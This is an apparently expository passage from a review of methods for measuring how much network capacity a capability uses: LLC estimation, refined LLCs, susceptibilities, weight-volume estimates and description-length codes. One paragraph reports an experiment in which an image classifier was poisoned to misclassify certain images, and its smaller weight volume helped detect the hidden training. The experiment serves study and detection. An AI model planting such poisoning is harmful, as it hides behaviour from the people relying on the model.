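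Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important setting. They recommend discarding all samples drawn before the loss levels off and warn that even a slow upward slope in the loss can mean a serious underestimate of the coefficient.

In a purely quadratic landscape, once the sampler has settled, a direction with eigenvalue h contributes ½ · h/(h + z) to the estimate, where z = γ/(nβ). This is half of what it contributes to MacKay's count, so the localizing term reintroduces the threshold that the LLC itself doesn't have.

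The length of the run sets a second threshold, because a direction needs about 1/(η(nβh + γ)) steps to settle. For a ResNet18 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), Lau and colleagues used a step size of 2 × 10⁻⁷, γ = 1 and runs of up to 3,000 steps. If n is 50,000, the number of training images, a direction with eigenvalue 1 reaches about 94 percent of its contribution of one half by the end of the longest runs, and a direction with eigenvalue 0.01 reaches about 3 percent. Such an estimate is closer to a count of fairly steep directions than to the exponent in the limit of small ε. If the network has a long tail of small eigenvalues, like the one Meterez and colleagues measured in a language model, the estimate could be far from that exponent.

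### Tests where the true value is known

Checking the estimator requires networks whose LLC is known. The best available are deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in turn, with no nonlinearity in between. They compute only what a single matrix could, but their minima cross one another as in the u²v² example. Miki Aoyagi derived a formula for their learning coefficient in 2024.

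*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) uses this formula to test the estimator on networks with up to 100 million weights. Lau and colleagues' experiments cover 545 randomly built networks with about 1,000 to 100 million weights. The smallest networks needed 10,000 sampling steps, and the largest needed 50,000 steps with a step size 25 times smaller. The estimates were close to the theoretical values over the whole range, including when the starting point came from ordinary training. On a small ReLU network, SGLD also agreed with a slower sampler that computes the gradient on all the data.

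These results are encouraging but partly reflect tuning, since the recommended settings came largely from experience with linear networks. The comparison was also inexact, because Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest LLC among all the best weight settings, which is only a lower bound for the LLC at a particular one. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) avoided this problem in *From Global to Local* by constructing weight settings whose LLC they could calculate. Plain SGLD estimated the LLC accurately at typical minima but consistently underestimated it at the most degenerate ones, where the volume shrinks most slowly. Many of its runs also diverged at the step sizes where its average error was close to zero. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, which adapts the step size for each weight, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes, though it overestimated the LLC at typical minima. No existing theorem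 guarantees that any of these samplers converges on a landscape with such degenerate minima.

Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, found larger errors. They wrote an algorithm that computes the LLC exactly for models with two parameters and a suitable polynomial form, then applied it to small networks that square their activations and reuse the same weights in every layer. They ran SGLD on the same networks with one fixed group of settings:

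| Layers | Exact LLC | SGLD estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.154 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.038 | 64.5% |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.014 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 75.2% |

Better settings might have reduced these errors. The estimates rank the networks correctly, which is enough for many uses, such as following one network through training. But working out what share of a network a capability occupies requires accurate ratios. The exact LLC of the one-layer network is 31 times that of the five-layer network, but the estimates give a ratio of about 113.

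### Estimates on trained networks

For a ReLU network with 1.86 million weights trained on the MNIST handwritten digits, Lau and colleagues estimated an LLC of about 1,000, equivalent to about 2,000 pinned directions. Abbas and colleagues reported an effective dimension of 23,474 for a much smaller network on the same digits, so absolute values are hardly comparable across measures. In the ResNet18 experiments, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy, even among networks whose training loss was zero.

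Lau and colleagues also trained a transformer with 3.36 million parameters ten times on text and got very similar estimates each time, again a tiny fraction of the parameter count. The estimate is therefore repeatable, but it could still be wrong. Nobody knows the true LLC of a transformer trained on text, and Furman and Lau think that finding true values for nonlinear networks will take substantial new mathematics. On another small transformer, Hitchcock and Hoogland found that plain SGLD with too large a step size could return plausible but inaccurate numbers with no obvious warning, whereas the preconditioned sampler failed visibly.

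Trained networks also seldom sit at a minimum of the loss. Training usually stops early, and penalties that keep weights small shift the stopping point. If there is a lower loss nearby, the sampler can find it, which can make the estimate negative. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) interprets the estimate as an LLC only near a local minimum. As with the Hessian, the problem is worse for a single capability. The next section discusses this problem for refined LLCs, which cover one component or one kind of data, and describes a test of the sampler on the language model Pythia-1B.

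### Memorizing and generalizing in modular addition

Addition modulo p works like a clock with p hours. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. A network can learn it by memorizing the table of sums or by finding the rule. Some networks memorize first and find the rule later, an effect known as grokking. The training loss falls early, and performance on unseen sums improves abruptly much later.

Cullen and colleagues derived the LLC for networks that solve this task with one hidden layer of K neurons and a squaring activation. Each neuron has 3p weights: 2p incoming weights, which encode the two numbers, and p outgoing weights. One direction per neuron is free, because scaling up the incoming weights and scaling down the outgoing ones leaves the function unchanged. For a typical solution in a network that isn't too wide, this gives

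λ = K(3p − 1)/2

With p = 23 and K = 20, the LLC is 680, just below half the parameter count (690). The large reductions come from redundant neurons. If the solution uses only 5 distinct neurons, the formula gives 170, under some further conditions.

Cullen and colleagues describe grokking as a move from a memorizing solution with a higher LLC to a generalizing solution with a lower one. Their LLC estimates, which use only the training data, tracked the start of generalization on unseen data. The theory explains why the generalizing solution is preferable in Bayesian terms, but not when training will reach it.

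When researchers first applied the SGLD estimator to modular addition, the estimate grew in proportion to p in networks that had learned the rule. In networks trained on random tables, which have no rule to learn, it grew roughly with p², as does the number of table entries. The estimates for networks that had learned the rule were up to about twice the theoretical value for a single circuit, but they hardly depended on how many copies of the circuit a network had learned. For one value of p, networks with between 4 and 7 circuits had estimates within about 10 percent of one another. If this holds more widely, the LLC can miss redundant copies of a capability, even though each copy uses weights.

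### Upper bounds from theory

Exact values remain rare, but upper bounds now cover more kinds of networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives a bound for networks with one hidden layer at some of the singular points that earlier formulas could not handle. The calculation starts with the number of weights coming into the hidden neurons that the task doesn't require. It subtracts increasing amounts from that number without going below zero, up to a limit set by the number of outgoing weights. Each subtraction adds one half to the bound.

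Suppose a network has one input, one output and ten hidden neurons, its correct output is always zero, and every derivative of its activation function at zero is nonzero. The items then have sizes 1, 2, 3 and so on, with one item of each size. Exactly four items fit within the limit of 10, since 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, so the LLC is at most 2, compared with 10 for half the parameter count. Kurumadani's bound agrees with the known exact values when there is one input, but with more inputs the true value can be lower than the bound.

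Spare neurons therefore add a little to the LLC. This network has learned no capability, yet its LLC is 2 because the weights must still keep the output at zero. The LLC thus fails the requirement that a measure of occupied capacity be zero when the capability is absent, so one has to check the score separately.

For very wide networks with H hidden neurons, M inputs and N outputs, *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (2026) derives an upper bound of

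(M/2) · (2NH^M / (M − 1)!)^(1/(M+1))

With one input and one output, the bound is √(2H)/2, or 2.24 for H = 10, close to the 2 from the shopping rule. Doubling the number of neurons doubles the number of weights but raises the bound by about 41 percent. With more inputs, the bound grows faster, though still more slowly than the number of weights.

### Measuring the volume itself

The LLC describes how fast the volume shrinks as the tolerance tightens, so two networks can have the same LLC and very different volumes at a given tolerance. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the volume itself. Their region contains every setting of the weights that can be reached in a straight line from the trained weights before the KL divergence from the original network's outputs exceeds a cutoff, normally 0.01 nats. They estimate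 the probability that weights drawn at random from the initialization distribution would land in this region. Like the behavioural loss of Bushnaq and colleagues, the KL divergence can be used even if the network isn't at a minimum of the training loss.

To estimate the volume, Scherlis and Belrose choose random directions, find the distance r to the edge of the region in each, and average rⁿ, where n is now the number of weights. A few directions with very large r dominate this average, and a random sample almost always misses them, so the result is typically millions of orders of magnitude too small. To reduce this error, they use gradient statistics that the Adam training algorithm already stores to sample flatter directions more often, then correct for the uneven sampling. This method is very unlikely to produce a large overestimate, so they treat a larger result as more accurate.

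Scherlis and Belrose estimate a probability of 1 in 10^360,000,000 for Pythia-31M, a language model with 31 million parameters. This equals about 39 bits per parameter, more than the 32 bits commonly used to store one. Either the estimated volume is still far too small, or many trained weights lie far outside the usual range of initial weights. Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the truth.

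Their comparisons are more informative. The volume fell as Pythia-31M trained, as expected if the network was learning more. They also trained two copies of an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters and "poisoned" one by training it to misclassify a separate set of images. The poisoned network had the smaller volume, even when they measured it on clean training images, where the two networks behaved alike.

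The volume of Pythia-31M was roughly proportional to the cutoff raised to the power n/2, as it would be if the network had no flat directions. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that this is because they used the KL divergence or a bell-curve prior. The sampling method could also produce this exponent. Along a typical direction, the KL divergence grows with the square of the distance, so r is proportional to the square root of the cutoff, and rⁿ to the cutoff to the power n/2, however many flat directions the network has. In the four-weight network, only directions that lie almost entirely within the free weights would reveal that the true exponent for capability A is 1 rather than 2. Random sampling easily finds such directions among four weights, but would almost never find them among 31 million. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that language models lack flat directions.

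Scherlis and Belrose also propose measuring the KL divergence on a narrow set of inputs, such as math problems. They speculate that the resulting volume could indicate how difficult the problems are for the model, but have not tested this.

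## Can the coefficient be measured for one component or one kind of data?

The LLC of a whole network on all its training data doesn't show how the network divides its capacity among capabilities. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, narrowed the measurement in two ways. They let only the weights of one component C move, keeping all other weights at their trained values, and they measured the loss on a chosen distribution of data q. Let V(ε) be the volume of settings of C's weights that raise the loss on q by less than ε. The refined LLC is then

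λ(C, q) = lim log₂ [V(ε) / V(ε/2)] as ε → 0

If V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, the ratio is 2^λ, so the formula gives the same exponent as in the previous section. It also means that λ is the number of bits needed to narrow down the component's weights enough to halve the excess loss. Wang and colleagues estimate λ by running SGLD as before, but updating only C's weights and drawing the data from q.

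They call the result weight-refined if only the component is restricted, and data-refined if only the data are. One can also restrict both. In the four-weight network, each weight can serve as a component:

| Weights allowed to move | Loss on A | Loss on B | Sum of both losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| w₂ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| w₃ | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| w₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| all four | 1 | 1 | 3/2 |

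The last column contains the weight-refined LLCs, the bottom row contains the data-refined ones, and the cell where they meet contains the ordinary LLC. The other cells contain LLCs restricted in both weights and data. The LLC of w₂ is 1/2 on both A and B, because the two capabilities share this weight.

Of the measures discussed so far, this combination comes closest to measuring how much of a component serves a capability, because one can choose both a part of the network and a distribution of inputs. Wang and colleagues interpret the weight-refined LLC as the information a component holds about all the patterns in the training data, and the combined version as the information the component holds about the patterns in q. As with the ordinary LLC, one has to check the score separately, because some of the constraints may only keep the component from interfering with other components.

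### Attention heads in a very small transformer

Wang and colleagues tried the refined LLC on a transformer with about 3 million parameters, trained on part of the Pile, a large collection of text. The model had two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLPs (the blocks that process each position separately in ordinary transformers). They first sorted the heads by behavior. Two heads attended to the previous token and one to the current token. Two were induction heads, which continue repeated sequences by predicting B after A if B followed A earlier in the text. The other 11 were multigram heads, which store common token sequences such as "prevent … from".

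In the second layer, heads that memorized more sequences tended to have higher weight-refined LLCs. The induction heads and a bracket-matching head, which follow simple rules, had lower ones. This is what one would expect if storing a list of sequences takes up more capacity than implementing a rule. However, Wang and colleagues counted memorized sequences only in a sample of the data, the 1,000 token positions where ablating each head harmed prediction most.

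The heads had similar LLCs early in training, but these later diverged. Wang and colleagues used an algorithm to group the heads by the shape of their LLC curves over training. The groups closely matched the head types, and groups fitted to one training run mostly carried over to three others. They chose the number of groups by eye, and they write that they could not have grouped the heads confidently from the LLCs at the end of training.

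The two induction heads had nearly identical weight-refined LLCs at the end of training, but when measured on computer code, one head had a clearly higher value. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head would specialize in patterns common in code. Ablation supported the prediction, since removing the head harmed performance most on repeated sequences with punctuation and special characters.

They also replaced the correct next tokens with the predictions of a one-layer transformer, which can learn only simpler sequences. The refined LLC then measures how much these simpler sequences constrain each head. Midway through training, this value began to fall in the multigram heads of the first layer, which suggested that their function was shifting from predicting simple sequences to something else. One of them had completed words such as "transformation" early in training but later helped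 to match brackets. Further ablations showed that the bracket-matching head in the second layer had come to depend on the first-layer heads when brackets were nested.

Resample ablation and the trace of the Hessian (the sum of its eigenvalues) take less compute than the refined LLC. At the end of training, resample ablation ranked the heads in nearly the same order as the refined LLC, and the Hessian trace gave a similar order. The Hessian trace was noisier over training, especially on code, so the main advantage of the refined LLC in this experiment was clearer curves. Wang and colleagues trust the order of their estimates but not the values. With their sampler settings (γ = 200, nβ = 30), a direction in a quadratic landscape reaches half of its full contribution only at an eigenvalue of about 6.7, so their estimates leave out most of the constraint from flatter directions.

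### When the network is not at a minimum

As with the Hessian, the trained weights are rarely at a minimum of the loss on code or on brackets alone, so the estimate can be negative. Suppose a trained weight is 0 but the loss on the chosen data is ½(w − 0.1)², which is lowest at w = 0.1. The true exponent at that minimum is 1/2. If nβ is 1,000 and the localization is negligible, the samples center on 0.1 and the estimate is ½ − ½ · 1,000 · 0.1² = −4.5.

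Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, met this problem in the language model Pythia-1B. They ran the sampler with standard settings on strings of brackets, for several components and the full model, at four stages of training. At each setting, at least 21 of the 24 estimates were negative, because the sampler had in effect fine-tuned the model on the brackets. With the smaller step size, the median estimates were −172 and −544 at the two temperatures they tried.

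They avoid the problem as Bushnaq and colleagues' behavioural loss does, by measuring the KL divergence from the trained model's own predictions. The trained weights always minimise this divergence but, as before, the estimate also counts weight directions that only preserve wrong answers.

### A test on bracket matching in Pythia-1B

To check whether the refined LLC agrees with ablation results about a component's role, Ji and colleagues chose a task with a known algorithm. The task is to predict the next closing bracket in a string of nested brackets of four kinds, and the algorithm keeps a stack of open brackets and closes the most recent one. Pythia-1B's top prediction is right at 59.5 percent of the scored positions, and most of its errors are opening brackets, which are usually legal there too. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranks the right one first 86 percent of the time.

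Ablation and related interventions first identified a circuit without using any geometry. It contains 26 of Pythia-1B's 144 components (eight attention heads and one MLP in each of 16 layers). These 26 encode the brackets, update the stack, read the required type and produce the answer. To check the circuit, the part of their output that encodes the stack was removed. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4 to 14.8 percent, whereas removing random parts of the same size left it between 58.4 and 62.6 percent.

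They then measured the geometry of all 144 components at the 154 checkpoints saved during the model's training. They allowed only small weight changes that barely affected the predictions, and measured each weight in units of the typical weight size in its matrix. The Fisher trace, the sum of the eigenvalues of the component's Fisher matrix, gives the total steepness. Half of MacKay's count, computed from the same eigenvalues, estimates the LLC. For comparison, they set each component's output to zero and recorded the KL divergence from the intact model on the same strings.

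At the last checkpoint, the LLC estimates and the ablation effects had a rank correlation of 0.64 (1 would mean the same order, 0 no relation). It was 0.51 among the heads and 0.80 among the MLPs. But the threshold z was 0.1, and all the eigenvalues of a typical head added up to only about 0.1. When every eigenvalue is well below z, MacKay's formula gives roughly the Fisher trace divided by z instead of a count of directions, and the estimates ranked the components almost exactly as the trace did (0.997). The 0.64 is therefore evidence that total steepness correlates with importance, but little evidence about the number of directions.

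On natural text with brackets, the correlation fell to 0.16, and among the heads alone it was slightly negative. This sample had only 177 closing brackets, and Ji and colleagues had not established the circuit on natural text. The correlations also depended on the choice of units, which makes any single figure hard to interpret. They rose to 0.86 on the bracket strings and 0.56 on natural text when Ji and colleagues let every weight move within the same absolute range, instead of scaling the range to the weight's typical size.

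The choice of what to score may matter even more. For 18 components, Ji and colleagues repeated the measurement, scoring only the relative probabilities of the four closing brackets instead of the probabilities of all tokens. The median estimate fell by about a third on the bracket strings, and to about 1/1,700 of its previous value on natural text. Measuring bracket matching would therefore require scoring it alone, since nearly all of the original estimate on natural text came from something other than which bracket to close, perhaps whether to close one at all.

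### Does the measure follow a component's growth?

The 154 checkpoints allow a harder test of whether a component's geometry changes when its importance does. Changes in a component's Fisher trace between neighboring checkpoints had a median rank correlation of 0.51 with changes in its ablation effect, after adjusting for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. But the correlation was almost the same (0.50) when Ji and colleagues replaced each component's ablation effect with the median effect of all 144 components. It was 0.26 when they used the ablation effect of a different component chosen at random. The association is therefore largely a trend across the whole model, and is weak evidence about any one component.

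Lowering the threshold to one millionth gives something closer to a count of constrained directions. Changes in this count were more specific to the component, correlating at 0.40 with its own ablation effect and 0.13 with the median effect. However, the result came mostly from the 118 components outside the circuit, where the correlation was 0.47, compared with only 0.09 for the 26 components in the circuit. Ji and colleagues conclude that a circuit component becomes more important by having a stronger effect along directions the task already constrains.

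A component may do a hundred times more for a capability and still occupy no more directions, as a one-weight example of theirs shows. Let the model's output be a bell curve with variance 1 and mean sθ, where the trained weight θ is 1 and s is a fixed, nonzero strength. The KL divergence is ½s²(θ − 1)², so the LLC is 1/2 for every s. Setting θ to zero raises the divergence to s²/2, which can be arbitrarily large or small depending on s.

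One quantity, the gain Fisher, did follow ablation closely. It measures how steeply the KL divergence rises when one scales a component's whole output slightly up or down, and its changes correlated with those of the ablation effect at 0.97. This is partly to be expected, because ablation scales the same output all the way to zero. The gain Fisher measures steepness in only one direction, so it indicates how important a component is but can't show how many of its weights are in use.

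A component's geometry also depends on the rest of the network. Ji and colleagues built hybrid models that took the component's own weights, the layers before it and the remaining weights from different checkpoints. The component's own weights accounted for 21 percent of the changes in its Fisher trace, the preceding layers for 35 percent and the remaining weights for 44 percent. The preceding layers accounted for the whole rise in the trace late in training, while changes in the component's own weights lowered it. A rising value therefore doesn't mean that the component itself has learned more.

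Keeping the rest of the network fixed can also hide a component's contribution. Suppose a network's output is a + b − ab, with both weights at 1. Changing either weight alone leaves the output at 1, so each has a refined LLC of 0, but setting both to zero changes the output to 0. The eight heads in Pythia-1B's first layer behaved somewhat like this partway through training, when removing all of them together did far more harm than expected from removing each one separately.

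### The spectrum of a single component

These measurements also give a count of constrained directions for one component and one narrow task, which the earlier spectra did not. The count still depended on the threshold. For a head with a Fisher trace of 0.1, the median results imply about 280 constrained directions at z = 10⁻⁴ and about 4,300 at z = 10⁻⁶, out of 2.1 million weights. Over this range, the count grew about fourfold each time the threshold fell tenfold.

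If the eigenvalues follow a power law, this growth corresponds to the i-th eigenvalue falling off roughly as i^−1.7. Meterez and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.96 for a whole model on general web text. The spectrum may therefore be steeper for one component and a narrow task, although the two experiments used different models and units. The count still depends heavily on the threshold. Below 10⁻⁶ it grew even faster, by factors of 6.7 and then 8.4, and never levelled off.

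Fourth-order effects hardly changed the result. For very small random changes of the weights, the KL divergence matched its second-order approximation to within 0.04 percent. At z = 10⁻⁴, correcting for higher-order effects changed the estimate by a median of 0.03 percent. As long as the predictions stay almost the same, estimating the LLC of a component of Pythia-1B therefore gives almost no information beyond MacKay's count, computed from the Fisher spectrum. The true exponent, in the limit of small ε, could still be different, but no measurement has come near that limit.

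### How far the sampler moves the weights

Ji and colleagues did not use SGLD for these comparisons because they found that it moved the weights too far. With standard settings, 160 updates moved them by about three times their typical size at the smaller step size and about seven times at the larger. None of the 48 runs at any setting ended with predictions close to the original model's.

The noise causes most of this movement. Each weight's random displacement grows with the square root of the number of steps, and the pull toward the trained weights is too weak to stop it. Ji and colleagues calculate that holding the displacement to a twentieth of a typical weight would require a γ of about 700,000, instead of the standard 100. At that strength the loss gradient has almost no influence, so the samples reflect little more than the bell curve that the pull imposes.

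In a separate sweep with even weaker localization, sampling raised the full model's average loss on closing brackets from 1.38 nats to 10.56 at the last checkpoint. Guessing uniformly among all 50,304 tokens would give 10.83 nats, so the sampled models did little better than chance. Yet the estimates formed a smooth curve over training and correlated at 0.99 with the negative of the trained model's loss. The sampled loss was high throughout, so subtracting the trained model's falling loss was enough to produce a rising curve. A plausible LLC curve therefore does not prove that the sampler has measured the local geometry.

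It is unclear how far this undermines the results on the small transformer. With γ = 200, a weight in a flat direction has a standard deviation of about 0.07, which would be several times the size of a typical weight in Pythia-1B, though weights in the smaller model may be larger. Wang and colleagues confirmed the head types and the code specialization by ablation, so those findings don't rest on the sampler alone. For larger models, researchers should at least report how much the sampled weights change the predictions.

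### Features instead of components

A capability may not correspond to a single head or MLP. *Feature Targeted LLC Estimation Distinguishes SAE Features from Random Directions* therefore uses a function computed inside the network, which is the strength of one direction in a layer's activations, set to zero below a threshold. The loss is the squared difference between this value before and after the weights change, so the trained weights are again an exact minimum. The LLC of this loss measures how tightly the feature constrains the weights that compute it, wherever they are in the network.

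The experiment compared 500 random directions in layer 9 of GPT-2 small with 500 found by a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that breaks a layer's activity into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. The SAE directions had higher LLC estimates on average, and a single cutoff separated nearly all of them from the random ones. A version of the estimate that measured the effect on the model's final output separated them less well. One ablation measure, the KL divergence after mean ablation on the 16 inputs where a direction was most active, did as well as the best LLC version.

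SAE directions had higher LLC estimates than random directions, but one commenter pointed out that the opposite result was also plausible, because a random direction mixes many features and could depend on more circuits. The reply agreed, and suggested that a real feature has a dedicated circuit on top of a background that all directions share. Other commenters considered random directions a weak baseline and suggested mixtures of SAE features instead. The sampler was also hard to tune, and its settings came from runs chosen because their graphs looked good. The experiment shows that the estimate contains some information about features, but not that its value measures the size of a circuit.

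### Susceptibilities

Estimating a refined LLC for thousands of kinds of data would take thousands of sampling runs. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, instead ask how a component would respond to a slight change in the data. They mix a small share h of new data q′ into the training distribution. Let φ be the rise in the training loss when only the component's weights move, and let ⟨φ⟩ be its average over the sampled weights. The susceptibility is

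χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩/dh at h = 0, which equals −Cov(φ, L′ − L)

where L is the loss on the training data and L′ the loss on the new data. The average of φ is related to the weight-refined LLC, so Baker and colleagues describe χ as a kind of rate of change of the LLC as the data shift. The covariance needs samples only from the original distribution. One set of samples can therefore serve for any number of new datasets, even for a single token in its context, and the network doesn't have to be at a minimum for each of them.

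After each head's average is subtracted, the sign also indicates the head's role. A negative value means that changes to the head that raise the overall loss tend to make the token less likely, so the head helps to predict it. A positive value suggests that the head suppresses the token. In a transformer with the same small design as the one Wang and colleagues studied, these values separated induction heads from multigram heads. The differences were subtle, because a single pattern of response accounted for 95 percent of the variation among heads in the first layer and 99 percent in the second.

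In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) removed this common pattern and grouped 780,000 tokens by how the heads of Pythia-14M responded to them. They found 510 interpretable clusters, such as words that begin sentences, exponents of 2 and commas in lists of email addresses. Half of the clusters matched features that SAEs had found in the larger Pythia-70M, and the clusters remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The clusters show which patterns the model distinguishes but don't measure how much capacity each pattern occupies, since two clusters of equal size could constrain very different numbers of weight directions.

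## How many bits does it take to describe what was learned?

A description length reflects both how many directions the data constrain and how tightly they constrain each one, while a count of directions reflects only the first. A weight that must be accurate to ten binary digits, for example, takes twice as many bits to write down as one that needs five. Bits can also be used to compare one capability with everything else a network has learned, provided both are measured with the same kind of code.

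### Two ways to send the labels

*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob. Both have the same inputs, such as photographs, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send the labels to Bob in as few bits as possible.

With a two-part code, Alice first sends the weights of a model and then the labels, encoded with that model's probabilities. The message has length

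L(w) − log₂ p(labels | inputs, w)

where L(w) is the number of bits she spends on the weights. Under the minimum description length principle, she chooses the weights that make the total smallest, so a more elaborate model has to save more bits on the labels than it costs.

Whether a better model shortens the total message depends on the number of labels. Suppose a crude model takes 100 bits and leaves 2 bits per label, while a better one takes 1,000 bits and leaves half a bit per label. The crude model gives the shorter message below 600 labels and the better one above. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) tested whether real networks switch in this way. Their networks had to judge whether a handwritten digit was above or below 5, and the digit's color was a simpler but less reliable clue than its shape. They calculated how many images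 it should take for shape to give the shorter message, and compared this with the number at which trained networks began to rely more on shape. In other runs, the extra clue was a set of watermarks, which was more complex than shape. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

A two-part code forces Alice to decide how precisely to write each weight, and a poor choice makes the message longer. A prequential code avoids the decision:

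1. Alice and Bob start with identical untrained networks and agree on a training procedure.
2. Alice encodes the first label with the untrained network's probabilities, and Bob decodes it.
3. Both train on that label in exactly the same way, so their networks stay identical.
4. Alice encodes the next label with the updated network, and so on.

At the end Bob has every label and can produce an exact copy of the trained network, although Alice never sent any weights. In practice they retrain only after each block of labels, to save computing time.

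*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) applied this code to MNIST. Without a model, the 60,000 training labels take about 199,000 bits. The prequential code took 4,100 bits, about 2 percent of that, with a network that classified 99.5 percent of the test images correctly. The 4,100 bits exclude the architecture and the training program, which Alice and Bob share in advance.

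### The area above the final loss

Each label costs as many bits as the network's loss on it just before training on it. The whole message is therefore as long as the area under the loss curve. We can split this area in two:

Σ −log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ) = Σ [log₂ p_final(yᵢ) − log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ)] + Σ −log₂ p_final(yᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the network just before it trains on label yᵢ. The last sum is the number of bits the labels would take if Bob already had the final network. The sum in brackets is the number of extra bits needed because he starts without it. Since Bob ends up with the network as well as the labels, one can attribute these extra bits to the network. On a graph, they are the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line at the final loss.

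Suppose the loss averages 3 bits per label over the first 100 labels, 2 bits over the next 100 and 1 bit over the last 800. The message then takes 1,300 bits. The final network would encode all 1,000 labels at 1 bit each, so the area between the loss curve and the final loss is 300 bits, which is an estimate of how much information training stored in the weights. If the loss had dropped to 1 bit after ten labels, the estimate would be much smaller, because a few labels are enough to specify a model that training finds quickly.

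The area depends on whether the final loss is measured on the training labels or on new ones. Take 1,000 random labels from ten classes. No network can predict the next label better than chance, so the message takes at least about 3,320 bits. If the final network has memorized all the labels, its loss on them is zero, and the area is the full 3,320 bits. Its loss on new random labels is at least 3.32 bits each, which leaves no area. Yang and colleagues use the training labels and therefore count everything the weights hold. The excess description length of Donoway and colleagues, which a later section uses, is based on new labels and counts only what generalizes to them.

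The area is only an estimate, because nobody can extract those 300 bits from the message and rebuild the network from them. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) add in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that both lengths in the subtraction are upper limits on the shortest possible ones, so their difference could be too high or too low. Yang and colleagues partly justify the estimate. They prove that if a network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the average area is at least the description length of the trained weights, in a code adapted to the weights that training tends to produce. In their experiments on image classifiers, the area correlated at more than 0.9 with the gap between training and test performance.

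One can plot a separate loss curve for each kind of data, such as subtraction problems, and measure the area between the curve and its final loss. These areas add up to the total by construction, but the split depends on the order of training. If a network is trained on Spanish before Italian, most of the bits for what the two languages share will be counted in the Spanish area. The area for one kind of data is therefore a poor measure of how much capacity the related capability occupies in the finished network.

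### Sending the network without the data

Most of a prequential message for ordinary text encodes the text's unpredictability rather than what the network learned. Even a perfect model can't predict exactly which words come next, so Alice has to send bits to identify each token. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids sending these bits by having the network generate its own training data.

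At each step, a student network proposes many candidate batches of text, using random numbers that Bob can reproduce. Alice uses a teacher network, usually one training on real data, to select a candidate so that the selected batches follow the teacher's distribution. She sends only the candidate's number, and both copies of the student train on that batch. For large batches, this takes about as many bits as the KL divergence between teacher and student, which is close to zero when their distributions agree. For example, suppose the student gives heads a probability of one half and the teacher gives it three quarters. Sending the result of a particular toss from the teacher's distribution takes 0.81 bits on average, but if any sample from that distribution will do, Alice needs only about 0.19 bits per toss when she sends many at once.

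Bob can actually rebuild the student from the resulting message, although the student is an imitation of the teacher and not an exact copy. Qiu and colleagues report about 1 bit per parameter for language models trained with the most efficient balance of model size and data. At equal loss, larger models had shorter codes. Finzi and colleagues compared these code lengths with the area above the final loss on several groups of datasets. The area was typically several times larger, but the two measures correlated well within each group. The area is therefore more reliable for comparing similar training runs than for estimating an absolute number of bits.

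### The learning coefficient as a number of bits

The two-part code connects the LLC to description length. Suppose Alice can send any weights with an excess loss below ε, rather than the exact best ones. She then only has to specify a region of volume V(ε). If that region fills 1/1,024 of the weight space, specifying it takes 10 bits. In general, the number of bits is the logarithm of the ratio of the total volume to V(ε), which is about λ log(1/ε) by the volume law from the section on the LLC.

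A coarser description of the weights takes fewer bits but can add as much as ε per example to the total length, or nε over all n examples. In nats, the sum λ log(1/ε) + nε is smallest at ε = λ/n. Alice should therefore describe the weights more precisely as the number of examples grows, and this description takes λ log n nats plus a constant.

Urdshals and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem. They proved that a two-part code exists whose redundancy, the length beyond that of a code built from the true data distribution, is

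R = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1)

where λ is the learning coefficient at the true distribution, m is the whole number from the volume law, and O(1) stands for terms that stay bounded as n grows. With a million examples, log₂ n is about 20, so each unit of λ costs about 20 bits and each ordinary pinned direction about 10.

The bounded term, which includes the steepness of the directions, can still matter at realistic sizes. Lau and colleagues' estimate of about 1,000 for an MNIST network gives a leading term of about 15,900 bits at n = 60,000, nearly four times the length of Blier and Ollivier's whole message. The two experiments used different networks, so the figures don't contradict each other, but the leading term alone is a poor estimate of an actual message's length.

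The theorem also assumes that the examples are independent and that the network can represent the true distribution exactly. Successive words in a text are not independent, so Urdshals and colleagues suggest treating each chunk of text that fits in the model's context as a single example, which is reasonable for pretraining loss. But they write that their framework does not yet explain capabilities gained in later training, and is not strong enough to handle most tests of what a model can do, where a prompt calls for a long answer.

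### From volume to bits per weight

A computer stores weights on a grid. If the spacing is h and there are d weights, each cell of the grid has a volume of about hᵈ. Urdshals and colleagues require this cell to be no larger than the region of acceptable weights, whose volume is about ε^λ if one ignores the constant and the logarithmic factor. Setting hᵈ = ε^λ and taking logarithms gives

bits per weight = log₂(1/h) = (λ/d) log₂(1/ε)

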